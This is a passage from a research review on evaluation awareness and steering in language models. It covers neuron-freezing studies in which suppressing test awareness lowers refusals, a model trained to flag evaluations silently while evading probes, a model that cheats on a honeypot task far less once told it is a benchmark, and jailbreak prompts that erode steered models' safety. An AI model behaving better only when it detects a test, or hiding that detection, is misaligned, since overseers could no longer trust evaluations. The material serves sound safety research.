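In this study, a neuron is a single number inside one of the model's feed-forward blocks. The block multiplies that number by a fixed list of weights specific to the neuron and adds the result to the residual stream, so each neuron moves the stream in its own fixed direction, and moves it further when the number is larger.

To find the relevant neurons, the researchers had QwQ-32B work through AgentHarm five times, and a language model marked the sentences in which the reasoning mentioned a test. Then they compared each neuron's activation on those sentences with its activation on the rest of the same reasoning, using Cohen's d:

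d = (mean on marked sentences − mean elsewhere) / pooled standard deviation

They ranked all of the model's roughly 1.8 million neurons by the absolute value of d and selected between 1,000 and 30,000 of them, which is less than 2% even for the largest set. Comparing sentences within the same answers reduces some differences between harmful and harmless topics. Only 3 of the 147 marked sentences contained explicit refusals, so the method did not simply select neurons that respond to refusal wording.

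During new runs, the researchers froze each selected neuron at its average value from the unmarked text. As a control, they did the same to equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers. They also ran the experiments on three training stages of another model, OLMo 3. Across all models and tests, the models mentioned a test in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs before any neurons were frozen. Freezing 5,000 selected neurons reduced this to at most 1.4%, while freezing random neurons had little effect. QwQ-32B's scores on general tests of science, mathematics and following instructions did not noticeably fall.

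A model could stop mentioning tests but still recognise them. To check, Feng and colleagues built a probe from separate data, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains texts from testing and from deployment. They gave 280 of these texts to QwQ-32B, each followed once by the answer "Testing" and once by "Deployment", and used the mean difference between the activations at the two answers as the probe. On 120 other texts, a random testing text scored higher than a random deployment text 81% of the time. This slightly overstates the probe's performance, because they chose its layer on the same 120 texts.

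They then measured how far the intervention lowered the reading while the text stayed the same:

| Text and number of frozen neurons | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Passages mentioning a test, 30,000 | 4.09 | 0.48 |
| Prompts before any reasoning, 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Prompts before any reasoning, 30,000 | 1.98 | 1.07 |

The first row is good evidence that the intervention changed more than the words the model wrote. In the last row, random neurons account for 54% of the effect, so much of the fall there may come from general disruption. The probe's direction and the selected neurons may also both partly represent words such as "test", which would weaken the probe as a measure of recognition. The direction comes from the contrast between the answers "Testing" and "Deployment", and many of the strongest selected neurons make words such as "test" more likely.

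### Where the fall in refusals came from

Freezing the neurons could lower refusals by removing statements about tests that the model would otherwise condition its answer on. It could also weaken test awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output. Or the neurons could push the residual stream toward refusal directly, in which case freezing them could reduce that push.

To isolate the last of these, Feng and colleagues estimated a refusal direction at each layer from the difference between prompts the model usually refuses and prompts it usually answers. Neurons that push strongly along or against this direction were 4.1 to 6.5 times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones, but were still rare, at 111 of the 30,000.

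The researchers then repeated the intervention while leaving the refusal direction untouched. If Δ is the change that freezing makes to a block's output, and r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the new change is

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · r) r

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, the first for awareness and the second for refusal. Freezing the neurons changes the activation by (−4, −1), while the new version changes it by (−4, 0). Any difference in behaviour between the two versions must come from the refusal entry.

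On SorryBench, QwQ-32B refused 59.7% of requests normally, 54.0% with 10,000 neurons frozen, and 57.3% with those neurons frozen but the refusal direction preserved. The refusal component accounted for 3.3 points of the 5.7-point fall. The researchers divided the remaining 2.4 points by whether the model had mentioned a test in the original run. The table shows the shares at three sizes, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

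| Neurons frozen | Fall in refusals (points) | Missing statements about tests | Unstated awareness and other changes | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Missing statements explain only 4% to 10% of the fall, and every interval includes zero. The model mentioned a test in only 108 of 1,320 runs, and we estimate from the shares in the table that it would still have refused in about 88% to 91% of those runs without the statements, since requests that look like tests are often blatantly harmful. A simple mediation analysis would put the effect of the statements at 37 points, because the model refused in 93.5% of the runs where it mentioned a test and 56.5% of the selected runs where it did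 not. Mediation analysis fails when something else, here the request itself, affects both the concept and the outcome.

A model's statements about being tested may have more effect on other behaviour. In experiments described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, deleting these statements from a model's reasoning increased covert misbehaviour, and inserting them reduced it. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study in which the same kind of editing had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

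The middle column of shares is the hardest to interpret because it includes anything else the intervention changed, so it is only an upper limit on the role of unstated awareness. General disruption might account for much of it at 5,000 and 10,000 neurons. On the questions without statements about tests, freezing that many random neurons lowered refusals by about 1.7 and 1.4 points, and this column amounts to 1.2 and 2.2 points. At 20,000 neurons, disruption is a less likely explanation, because the column amounts to 4.4 points and freezing random neurons did not lower refusals. The estimate also depends on how well the refusal directions capture refusal. Using one direction from layer 44 for the whole model reduced the refusal component's share to 35% in one of two comparisons.

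### Is the refusal component a side effect?

If about half of the fall came from a refusal component, whether that half involved awareness depends on what counts as awareness inside the model. Awareness might be a pattern that forms in later layers and that the model uses when deciding whether to refuse. In that case, neurons that push toward both "test" and "refuse" are a common cause of awareness and refusal, and freezing them lowers refusals without awareness playing any part.

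But the activity of these neurons may itself be how the model represents a test. If so, recognising a test would make the model refuse partly through these neurons, and preserving the refusal direction would block part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Feng and colleagues describe the neurons as integrating awareness and refusal, which fits this view at least as well as the first.

The researchers froze the neurons throughout every prompt and answer, including where nothing suggested a test, and the neurons' activity varies for many reasons. Comparing harmful requests that look like tests with ones that look like messages from real users could help to show whether the fall in refusals depends on awareness. If freezing the neurons lowers refusals equally for both, the refusal component works largely independently of awareness. If the fall is concentrated in requests that look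 like tests, awareness probably causes refusals partly through these neurons. The results on questions without statements about tests do not settle this, because the model may have recognised some of those tests without saying so.

Feng and colleagues suggest suppressing awareness in safety tests while preserving the refusal component, so that the suppression does not make a model look less safe than it is. However, if the component is part of how awareness works, preserving it would make the model look safer than it is in deployment. Until researchers know whether it is, it seems best to report results both with and without the component preserved. With 10,000 neurons frozen, that would give a refusal rate of 54.0% to 57.3%, instead of the 59.7% from an ordinary test. These figures come from a single model, and Feng and colleagues did not repeat the refusal analysis on OLMo 3.

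### Measuring awareness that a model does not state

Every method in this section depends on a measure of awareness, and counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted is a poor one. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The count can also rise for reasons unrelated to recognition. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, says that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such comments than Opus 4.6, mainly because it refused more often and phrased its refusals differently.

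Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case in which researchers know when a model has silently recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about fictional models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it further to discourage it from mentioning tests or the symbol in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers when the prompt said only that the model was one of these fictional models, and in 94.3% when the prompt also said this was an evaluation.

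They then tested whether existing tools could predict the symbol from activations that came before it. The tools included ten probes (one of them built from Hua and colleagues' 16 prompt pairs), activation oracles, and 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes more likely. None did consistently better than chance. However, the researchers had built all the tools on the model before the training, which may have changed how the model represents tests. The symbol is also an imperfect label, since on AgentHarm it appeared in only 6.3% of answers even when the prompt said the task was an evaluation. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on one probe as the measure of awareness.

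A faulty measure also distorts the instrumental-variable ratio. If a readout detects only a quarter of the real change in awareness, the denominator is four times too small and the estimated effect is four times too large. This may partly explain why the ratios for stated awareness were above 1.

Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, show how several imperfect checks can correct for one another. In one experiment they use as an example, people read ten tips for spotting false news. About 82% answered each of three comprehension questions correctly, but only 66% got all three right. Someone who missed a question may still have understood and used other tips, so the tips can affect people whom the checks classify as unaffected, which violates the exclusion restriction. Using the three checks together, Nakamura and Imai estimated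 that more than 66% of people had absorbed the tips. The resulting estimate of the tips' effect was smaller than the instrumental-variable estimate but larger than the plain difference between the groups.

The method requires that the checks make unrelated errors. Among people who absorbed the tips, and among those who didn't, answering one question wrongly must not change the chance of answering another wrongly. For evaluation awareness, a researcher could combine a count of statements, a probe, and a direct question put to a copy of the run. But if the word "test" affects all three, their errors will be correlated and the correction won't work. The method also assumes that the treatment has no average effect on people it fails to engage, so a vector that lowers refusals without changing awareness would still bias its estimate.

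### What system cards leave unknown

Developers now publish figures on how often their models recognise tests, but readers can learn little from these figures about how that recognition affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, criticised the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on these grounds. According to the card, 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge gives the score.

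The card defines a score of 6 or more as evidence that awareness influenced a concrete choice, so the 43%, read literally, is a causal claim. But it rests on a judgement about each transcript, not on a comparison of the model's behaviour with and without awareness. cheema also finds the wording unclear, and objects that the card gives almost no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

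It isn't obvious whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a honeypot task. After peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line only reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. When Fable 5.2 recognises a test, its results may therefore look better than its ordinary behaviour.

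OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and similar obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the test's correct objective shifted its success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one shifted it in the opposite direction.

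peralice's added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured its behaviour. The second fact may have caused most of the change in behaviour, so "evaluation awareness" may be too broad a name for the state responsible. A steering vector built from prompts about evaluators and real users could also combine the two. To separate them, a researcher could build one vector for being tested and another for what the test measures, then compare their effects on the model's behaviour.

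## Could the model be responding to the experiment itself?

In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often after reading one line about what the benchmark measured. Human subjects also pick up hints about a study's purpose, and psychologists have long worried that some of their results are demand effects, caused by subjects' guesses about what the experimenter wants. In a steering study, a demand effect could make a gratitude vector seem to work when the model was only giving the answer the experimenter seemed to want.

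### The good subject

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how readily people cooperate with an experimenter. When the experimenter asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they tended to ask "Why?" Others who had first agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically responded to the same request by asking "Where?"

Orne's group then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. They gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions per sheet, and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Even when a card told subjects to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, they tended to continue for hours. They later explained the task to themselves as an endurance test or something similar. The trials were informal, with three or four people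 in each group.

Orne thought subjects want the study to succeed, so they try to work out the hypothesis and confirm it, often without realising it. He called the cues that convey the hypothesis the experiment's demand characteristics. They include rumours, the instructions and the procedure itself. For example, someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will expect the score to change. In one of his early studies, the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis. Very obvious cues may have the opposite effect, because subjects who see exactly what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in order to be honest.

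Asking subjects afterwards what they had guessed about the experiment is less informative than it seems. A subject who admits to knowing too much may spoil the data, so both subject and experimenter have a reason to avoid that admission, which Orne called a "pact of ignorance".

### How large are demand effects in people?

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested this worry by telling people what the researchers were looking for. They repeated five published political science designs in surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one design, respondents read a news article that either did or didn't stress a white supremacist group's right to free speech, then said whether they would tolerate a rally by the group. Some respondents, chosen at random, first received a hint about the study's purpose, an explicit statement of the hypothesis, or one of two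 opposite predictions.

On average, this information did not change the effects of the treatments. Some respondents were also offered money to answer as the researchers expected. The offer sometimes produced a detectable shift, but not on average across the experiments.

One explanation for the results, discussed in the statistics blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), is that the respondents hardly noticed the information. If so, the finding is reassuring about online surveys but is little evidence about subjects who read every word.

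De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, proposed a way to limit the damage without knowing how strong the demand is. The experimenter deliberately pushes some participants toward a higher response and others toward a lower one. If the natural demand is no stronger than these pushes, and people move in the requested direction, their behaviour without any demand must lie between the two results. Here is an invented example for the gratitude experiment, showing how often people choose the later payment:

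| | Told that researchers expect patience | Told that researchers expect impatience |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about gratitude | 66% | 58% |
| Wrote about a typical day | 52% | 46% |

The smallest effect compatible with these results is 58 − 52 = 6 points, and the largest is 66 − 46 = 20. Demand might account for much of the effect, but not all of it. De Quidt and colleagues tried the method in seven experiments with eleven standard economic games and around 19,000 participants, and found demand effects that Mummolo and Peterson describe as modest. A later review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough and that bounds work well when doubts remain.

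A framework by Corneille and Lush helps explain why these effects are often small. According to the summary in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), it separates awareness of the hypothesis, motivation to comply with it, and a strategy for responding. Mummolo and Peterson made respondents aware of the hypothesis, and in some conditions motivated them to comply, but the respondents still showed little ability to adjust their answers. Corneille and Lush also stress that demand can produce genuine experiences, not just pretence. A person who expects to feel grateful, for example, may come to feel it.

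Language models may meet all three conditions more easily than people do. Their training data include descriptions of many experiments, developers train them to follow instructions, and choosing the expected option takes no special skill. So the small effects in surveys are weak evidence that demand effects in models are small.

Steering has the advantage that the prompt can stay the same with and without the vector. A hint in that shared prompt can explain a difference between the two runs only if the vector changes how strongly the model responds to the hint. However, the vector can also introduce a hint of its own.

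### Contrast prompts that ask for a performance

A vector may carry such a hint if the contrast set contains instructions to act a part. Suppose a researcher builds a gratitude vector by comparing prompts that begin "Play a person who feels deeply grateful" with ordinary prompts. Only the first group involves playing a role, so the vector contains role-play as well as gratitude.

| Contrast set | What the vector may contain |
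|---|---|
| "Play a grateful person" against no instruction | Gratitude and role-play |
| "Play a grateful person" against "Play a resentful person" | The portrayal of a grateful character |
| A story about a favour against one about a purchase | Gratitude and other differences between the stories |

Using a role in both halves balances the contrast set, but the remaining direction may still represent gratitude only when the model is asked to perform it. The researcher can check this by testing whether readings along the vector rise on stories about favours, which contain no instruction.

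Another test is to add the vector while the model plays an ungrateful miser. The miser should become more thankful if the vector mainly represents gratitude, but more miserly if it mainly strengthens the model's commitment to its assigned role.

Short role descriptions can have large effects. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on language models and in some runs described the model as "warm, cooperative" and as someone who values group harmony highly. In a conformity experiment, this description raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity from 0.4% to 46.2% in the version that named the experiment. Bose does not treat this as evidence of a simulated personality, because the description comes close to telling the model to go along with the group. A steering vector built from such descriptions would be just as ambiguous, since it could represent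 either a personality or an instruction to conform.

### Questions that give away the answer

A manipulation check such as "How grateful do you feel?" names the concept the researcher hopes to find. If the vector makes the model more agreeable, or makes the word "grateful" more prominent, the rating may rise even if nothing else has changed. Asking about states the vector should not affect, such as homesickness or boredom, can reveal whether the model tends to report whatever the question mentions.

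The problem is worse when a check compares steering with a prompt, as Fan's did. After the writing task, giving a high gratitude rating was the obvious way for the model to stay consistent with what it had just written. The steered runs contained no such text. Part of the rise in the rating after writing may therefore be a demand effect. If so, Fan matched the vector's strength to an inflated target.

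### Experiments the model has read about

The outcome measure may also come from a published study. Researchers often reuse well-known tasks to measure patience or conformity, and a model may have learned both the task and its usual result.

Bose's study shows how to test for this. One of its tasks is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person judges which of several lines matches another after hearing a group unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. About a third of human participants go along with the group. Bose gave models either the textbook task or a disguised one with the same structure, which replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine group task. With no personality description, the models conformed at these rates:

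| Model | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Disguised, unnamed | Disguised, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes gave the correct answer and then wrote that it would follow the group, so in those cases it had not simply misjudged the lines. A researcher who tested only the named version would have found more conformity than people show, and might have attributed it to social pressure.

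The result doesn't show that the model recognised the experiment without help. No model conformed in the unnamed textbook version, where it would have had to recognise the experiment from the task alone. The name also contains the word "conformity", which could work as an instruction even for a model with no information about Asch. Bose suggests mislabelling the task to see whether behaviour follows the label, but has not yet done so.

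Disguising a task helped separate recall from a more general tendency. With the name and the agreeable personality, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% of textbook cases and 85.8% of disguised ones. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 46.2% to 3.8%, which suggests that its conformity depended on the familiar version.

The study's other four experiments, all on gpt-oss-120B, did not follow one pattern. People are usually more likely to persist with a failing project after investing in it, but the model showed no such effect. In a test of anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number influence an estimate, naming the experiment made no difference. The arbitrary number had no effect on the model's estimates of real quantities but almost completely determined its estimates of invented ones. The model had no other information about the invented quantities, so relying on the number may have been reasonable.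 Disguising a task with invented content can also remove knowledge that the model would normally use.

### Can a model notice the vector?

Researchers usually assume that a model does not detect changes to its activations, although people often know when they have received a treatment. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a way to test this assumption. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares his method to "targeted digital neurosurgery".

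In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) uses a method called concept injection. Lindsey tells the model in the prompt that researchers may insert a "thought" into its activations, and asks whether it detects one. Some trials include a steering vector for a known concept, and others include none. One vector came from the difference between a prompt in capital letters and an ordinary prompt. With this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

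Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified injected concepts about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey emphasises that the models usually failed and may have made up other details in their descriptions.

Training can make detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on 500 concepts to report injected vectors, then tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. Before training, the seven models detected between 0% and 8.1% of injections.

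Their analysis also suggests which vectors are easiest to notice. If activations vary in a simple bell-shaped way, the best possible detector for a known vector depends on

signal-to-noise ratio = c · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

This is the Mahalanobis length of the push, where Σ is again the covariance of natural activations, so a push that is unusual for the model is also easier to detect. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was near zero at strengths below 1 and exceeded 90% at a strength of 2.

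The trained models usually detected vectors from other methods if these had a cosine above 0.6 with the kind used in training, but almost never detected less similar ones. They also failed to detect most random vectors. So if a real vector and random null directions lead to different behaviour, the difference could still be a reaction to being steered, because the model may detect only the real vector.

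Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of the models toward wrong answers, the versions trained to detect steering gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. But the training had also damaged some models. Gemma's score on a set of maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, so these results may not apply to a model that could detect steering without such damage. The study did not test whether a model that detects a vector exaggerates the vector's effect to produce the result the researcher seems to want.

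### Is detection the same as introspection?

A model that correctly reports an injected thought might be observing its own state, or it might only be reacting to something unusual. Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own, and not just translate it into words. If a push toward the word "love" makes a model complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love", the fourth condition is not met. Lindsey's evidence on this condition is indirect. A model needs to do more than name the concept to say that it has noticed an unexpected thought.

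Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the design cannot show whether the model detects the injection or only that the trial is unusual, because every trial with an injection is also unusual. They added a condition in which only the text is unusual. In this condition, they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

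| Trial | Were the activations edited? | Is the model's state unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| "Obsessed" prompt | No | Yes |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, correctly detecting some injections and very rarely reporting one on normal trials. But they also often reported an injection when they had only read the "obsessed" prompt. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

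This is good evidence that these models do not specifically detect edits to their activations, but weaker evidence that they don't introspect. The prompt may have put the model into an unusual state, which a model could observe without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept this point. They also could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders don't have the necessary access to them.

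Other critics question whether models can identify what they have detected. According to Singh and colleagues, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that models could detect that something was wrong but often guessed a common concept when asked to name it. *Introspection or entropy?* asks whether an injection also makes models say "yes" to unrelated factual questions. If it does, a "yes" to the question about injected thoughts would be weak evidence that the model had detected one. The paper concludes that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

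Several results together make the best case for introspection. Claude named concepts before they appeared in its output. Versions of Claude trained not to refuse did better than some released models, so ordinary testing may underestimate the ability. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite a replication in which the middle layers of open models showed signs of detection that the final layers suppressed.

Singh and colleagues call a result on stable preferences the most carefully controlled positive finding in this literature. For that result, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy. Random weights determined how much each person cared about five features, and the training never stated these weights. In separate conversations, the models' reports of the weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind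 their choices. Models without the training scored about zero, so common sense could not explain the result. But the models may have stored facts about their new preferences during training, which they have no opportunity to do with a steering vector.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of this research and repeated existing tests on a wide range of models. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, although the most promising models remain closed to outside researchers. The present evidence supports the claim that some models can sometimes report that an injection has disturbed them, but nobody has shown that they do so by observing their own states.

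### What a self-report is worth as a manipulation check

The value of a report as a manipulation check depends mostly on how often it is right. Suppose a model detects 20% of injections and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs (the second figure is invented). A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the run contained an injection by 0.20 / 0.01 = 20, while a "no" multiplies them by 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81. So if a steered model denies feeling grateful, its denial is hardly any evidence that the vector failed.

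Someone running a steering experiment already knows that the vector is there and wants to know whether it raised gratitude. Even the "yes" doesn't show that. To show it, the model has to identify the concept, which is the harder part of the task, and do so without the vector simply making the right word more likely.

Steering can also make a model misreport why it did something. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, and Claude disowned it as an accident. When they also added a "bread" vector to the activations before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This report was false even though it depended on the model's internal state. A steered model that says it chose the later payment out of gratitude could be wrong in the same way.

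Self-report and behaviour may also respond to different directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models during a questionnaire about risk and during a risky task, using the same steering strength for both. They compared nine ways of building the vectors. The directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what the models did. So a vector can pass a questionnaire check without changing the disposition behind the behaviour, or fail the check and still change that disposition.

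Self-report should not be the only check, but it is still worth collecting, especially when it disagrees with other measures. If a probe and human raters detect more gratitude but the model's ratings do not change, either the vector's effects are narrower than its name suggests or the model's self-reports are inaccurate.

### Reducing demand and measuring what is left

Researchers can make it harder for the model to guess the purpose of an experiment. Tabach did this with people in a small study of whether a warning about AI detection changes how they write. Tabach told the 21 writers only that the study was about how people use AI writing tools, and showed each of them a single condition. The main outcome was the text they wrote, rather than anything they reported. At the end, Tabach asked them what the study was for, and nobody guessed. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants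 who work out the purpose may not admit it, which Orne called the "pact of ignorance". A model may likewise recognise a test without mentioning it.

A steering study can measure patience just as unobtrusively. The researcher could ask the model to help a user plan the sale of a car and record whether it recommends waiting for a better offer. The researcher should also give the model a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between payments. If the vector has an effect only on the questionnaire, the model's familiarity with the task is a likely explanation. If the vector has an effect only on the disguised version, the new content may have changed the problem, as it did in Bose's anchoring test.

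Disguise never removes every cue, so it helps to test how much the answers change when the model is told to expect opposite results. The researcher runs the model with and without the vector, saying in half of the runs that the expected result is patience and in the other half that it is impatience. The bounds are calculated the same way as for people, but they may be wide because a model that follows instructions closely could give whichever answer it is told is expected. If so, the task is too sensitive to stated expectations to support a conclusion about gratitude. This design also shows whether the vector makes the model more compliant, because the answers would then differ more between the two expectations with the vector than without it.

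The bounds hold only if the stated expectations are at least as strong as any natural demand. Changing these expectations also varies only the demand that comes through the prompt. If the vector contains an instruction to play a grateful person, that component can shift the results under both expectations. Only a better contrast set, or a test such as the ungrateful miser, can address this.

Measuring the check and the outcome in separate runs also prevents either question from influencing the answer to the other. A human study would need a second group of participants for this, but a model study needs only more runs. Combining two vector conditions, two expectations, two versions of the task, and separate runs for check and outcome gives 16 conditions. At 100 runs each, the total is 1,600 runs, which is small for a language model experiment. Bose, working independently, released data from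 41,904 trials, while Mummolo and Peterson needed more than 12,000 people to collect about 28,000 responses.

Runs are easy to repeat, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A thousand runs of one model on ten questions provide strong evidence about those questions but little about other questions or models. Extra runs are more useful for testing new tasks, wordings and contrast sets than for repeating the same ones.

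## What do published steering evaluations measure, and what do they leave out?

Most of the checks described so far come from studies designed to expose a particular weakness in steering. Ordinary evaluations usually measure whether steering produces the target behaviour, along with fluency, general ability and, more recently, side effects on other behaviour. Of the 12 earlier works reviewed in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), eight tested fluency or general ability, only two examined a behaviour closely related to the target, and none tested whether that behaviour held up under attack.

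### Success on the target behaviour

*AxBench* (2025) is a widely used benchmark that compares steering methods on up to 500 concepts, many of them topics such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its example texts come from a model told to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A second model then rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the user's request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

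overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method cannot succeed by producing gibberish about the right topic. But a model that included a fluent thank-you in every relevant answer would get the top rating for gratitude, whether or not it represented anyone as grateful.

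A low score is also ambiguous. In *AxBench*, features from sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled the features with a supervised method, and the features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of additional training. Some of the original features may therefore have been mislabelled, in which case the low scores partly reflected failed manipulations rather than a weakness of steering with features.

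Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, covered a wider range of targets, steering Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirates and famous scientists. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting, but only 51.4 for public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. Across all trials, relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. An answer can therefore score high on the trait while largely ignoring the question.

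Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, used more measures of the target than most. Their benchmark, PsySET, borrows tasks from research on human emotion. The model picks its current feeling from a list, describes the feeling freely, completes word fragments, recalls words, invents a personal memory and interprets ambiguous situations. A selection of the results for Llama-3.1-8B shows how much two of the measures can disagree:

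| Intervention | Open-ended text shows the emotion | Model picks the emotion from a list | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector at all layers | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

The vector at all layers worked better than the weaker vector at two layers when judged by the open-ended text, but it hardly worked at all when judged by the list. Random guessing among eight emotions would have scored about 12%, so the all-layer vector may have disrupted the model's ability to answer such questions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues regard the list as less informative for most uses. They found a similar disagreement for personality, where fine-tuned models did well on a questionnaire but worse on tests of behaviour and writing style.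 Success on one measure is therefore weak evidence that an emotion or trait has changed in general.

### Three forms of specificity

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. An intervention has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves a closely related property that should stay the same, and robust specificity if it still preserves that property when the inputs change, for example under an attack.

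Their main experiment tried to reduce overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. The related property is refusal of harmful requests. To test robustness, the researchers put 25 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, in front of 100 harmful requests. They applied five steering methods to four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

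The researchers also gave the methods a fair chance to be specific. They built the vectors from examples that included harmful requests with proper refusals, and they chose the strength that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones. The table shows changes in percentage points for the mean-difference vector.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | General knowledge | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreak prompts |
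|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | +8 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen-7B | +10 | −3 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama-3B | +32 | +1 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma-2B | +18 | 0 | +4 | −16 |

An evaluation that tested only general knowledge and ordinary harmful requests would have found little wrong in most of these cases, because the losses appeared mainly under attack. Even a method that removes the part of the vector shared with genuine refusal lost 9 to 25 points under attack. The researchers report a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory. The models still answered well from memory without a text, but irrelevant text misled them more often.

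Goyal and Daumé examined activations in Qwen-7B to explain the losses under attack. Activations for harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt were close to those for harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests also affects the jailbreak requests.

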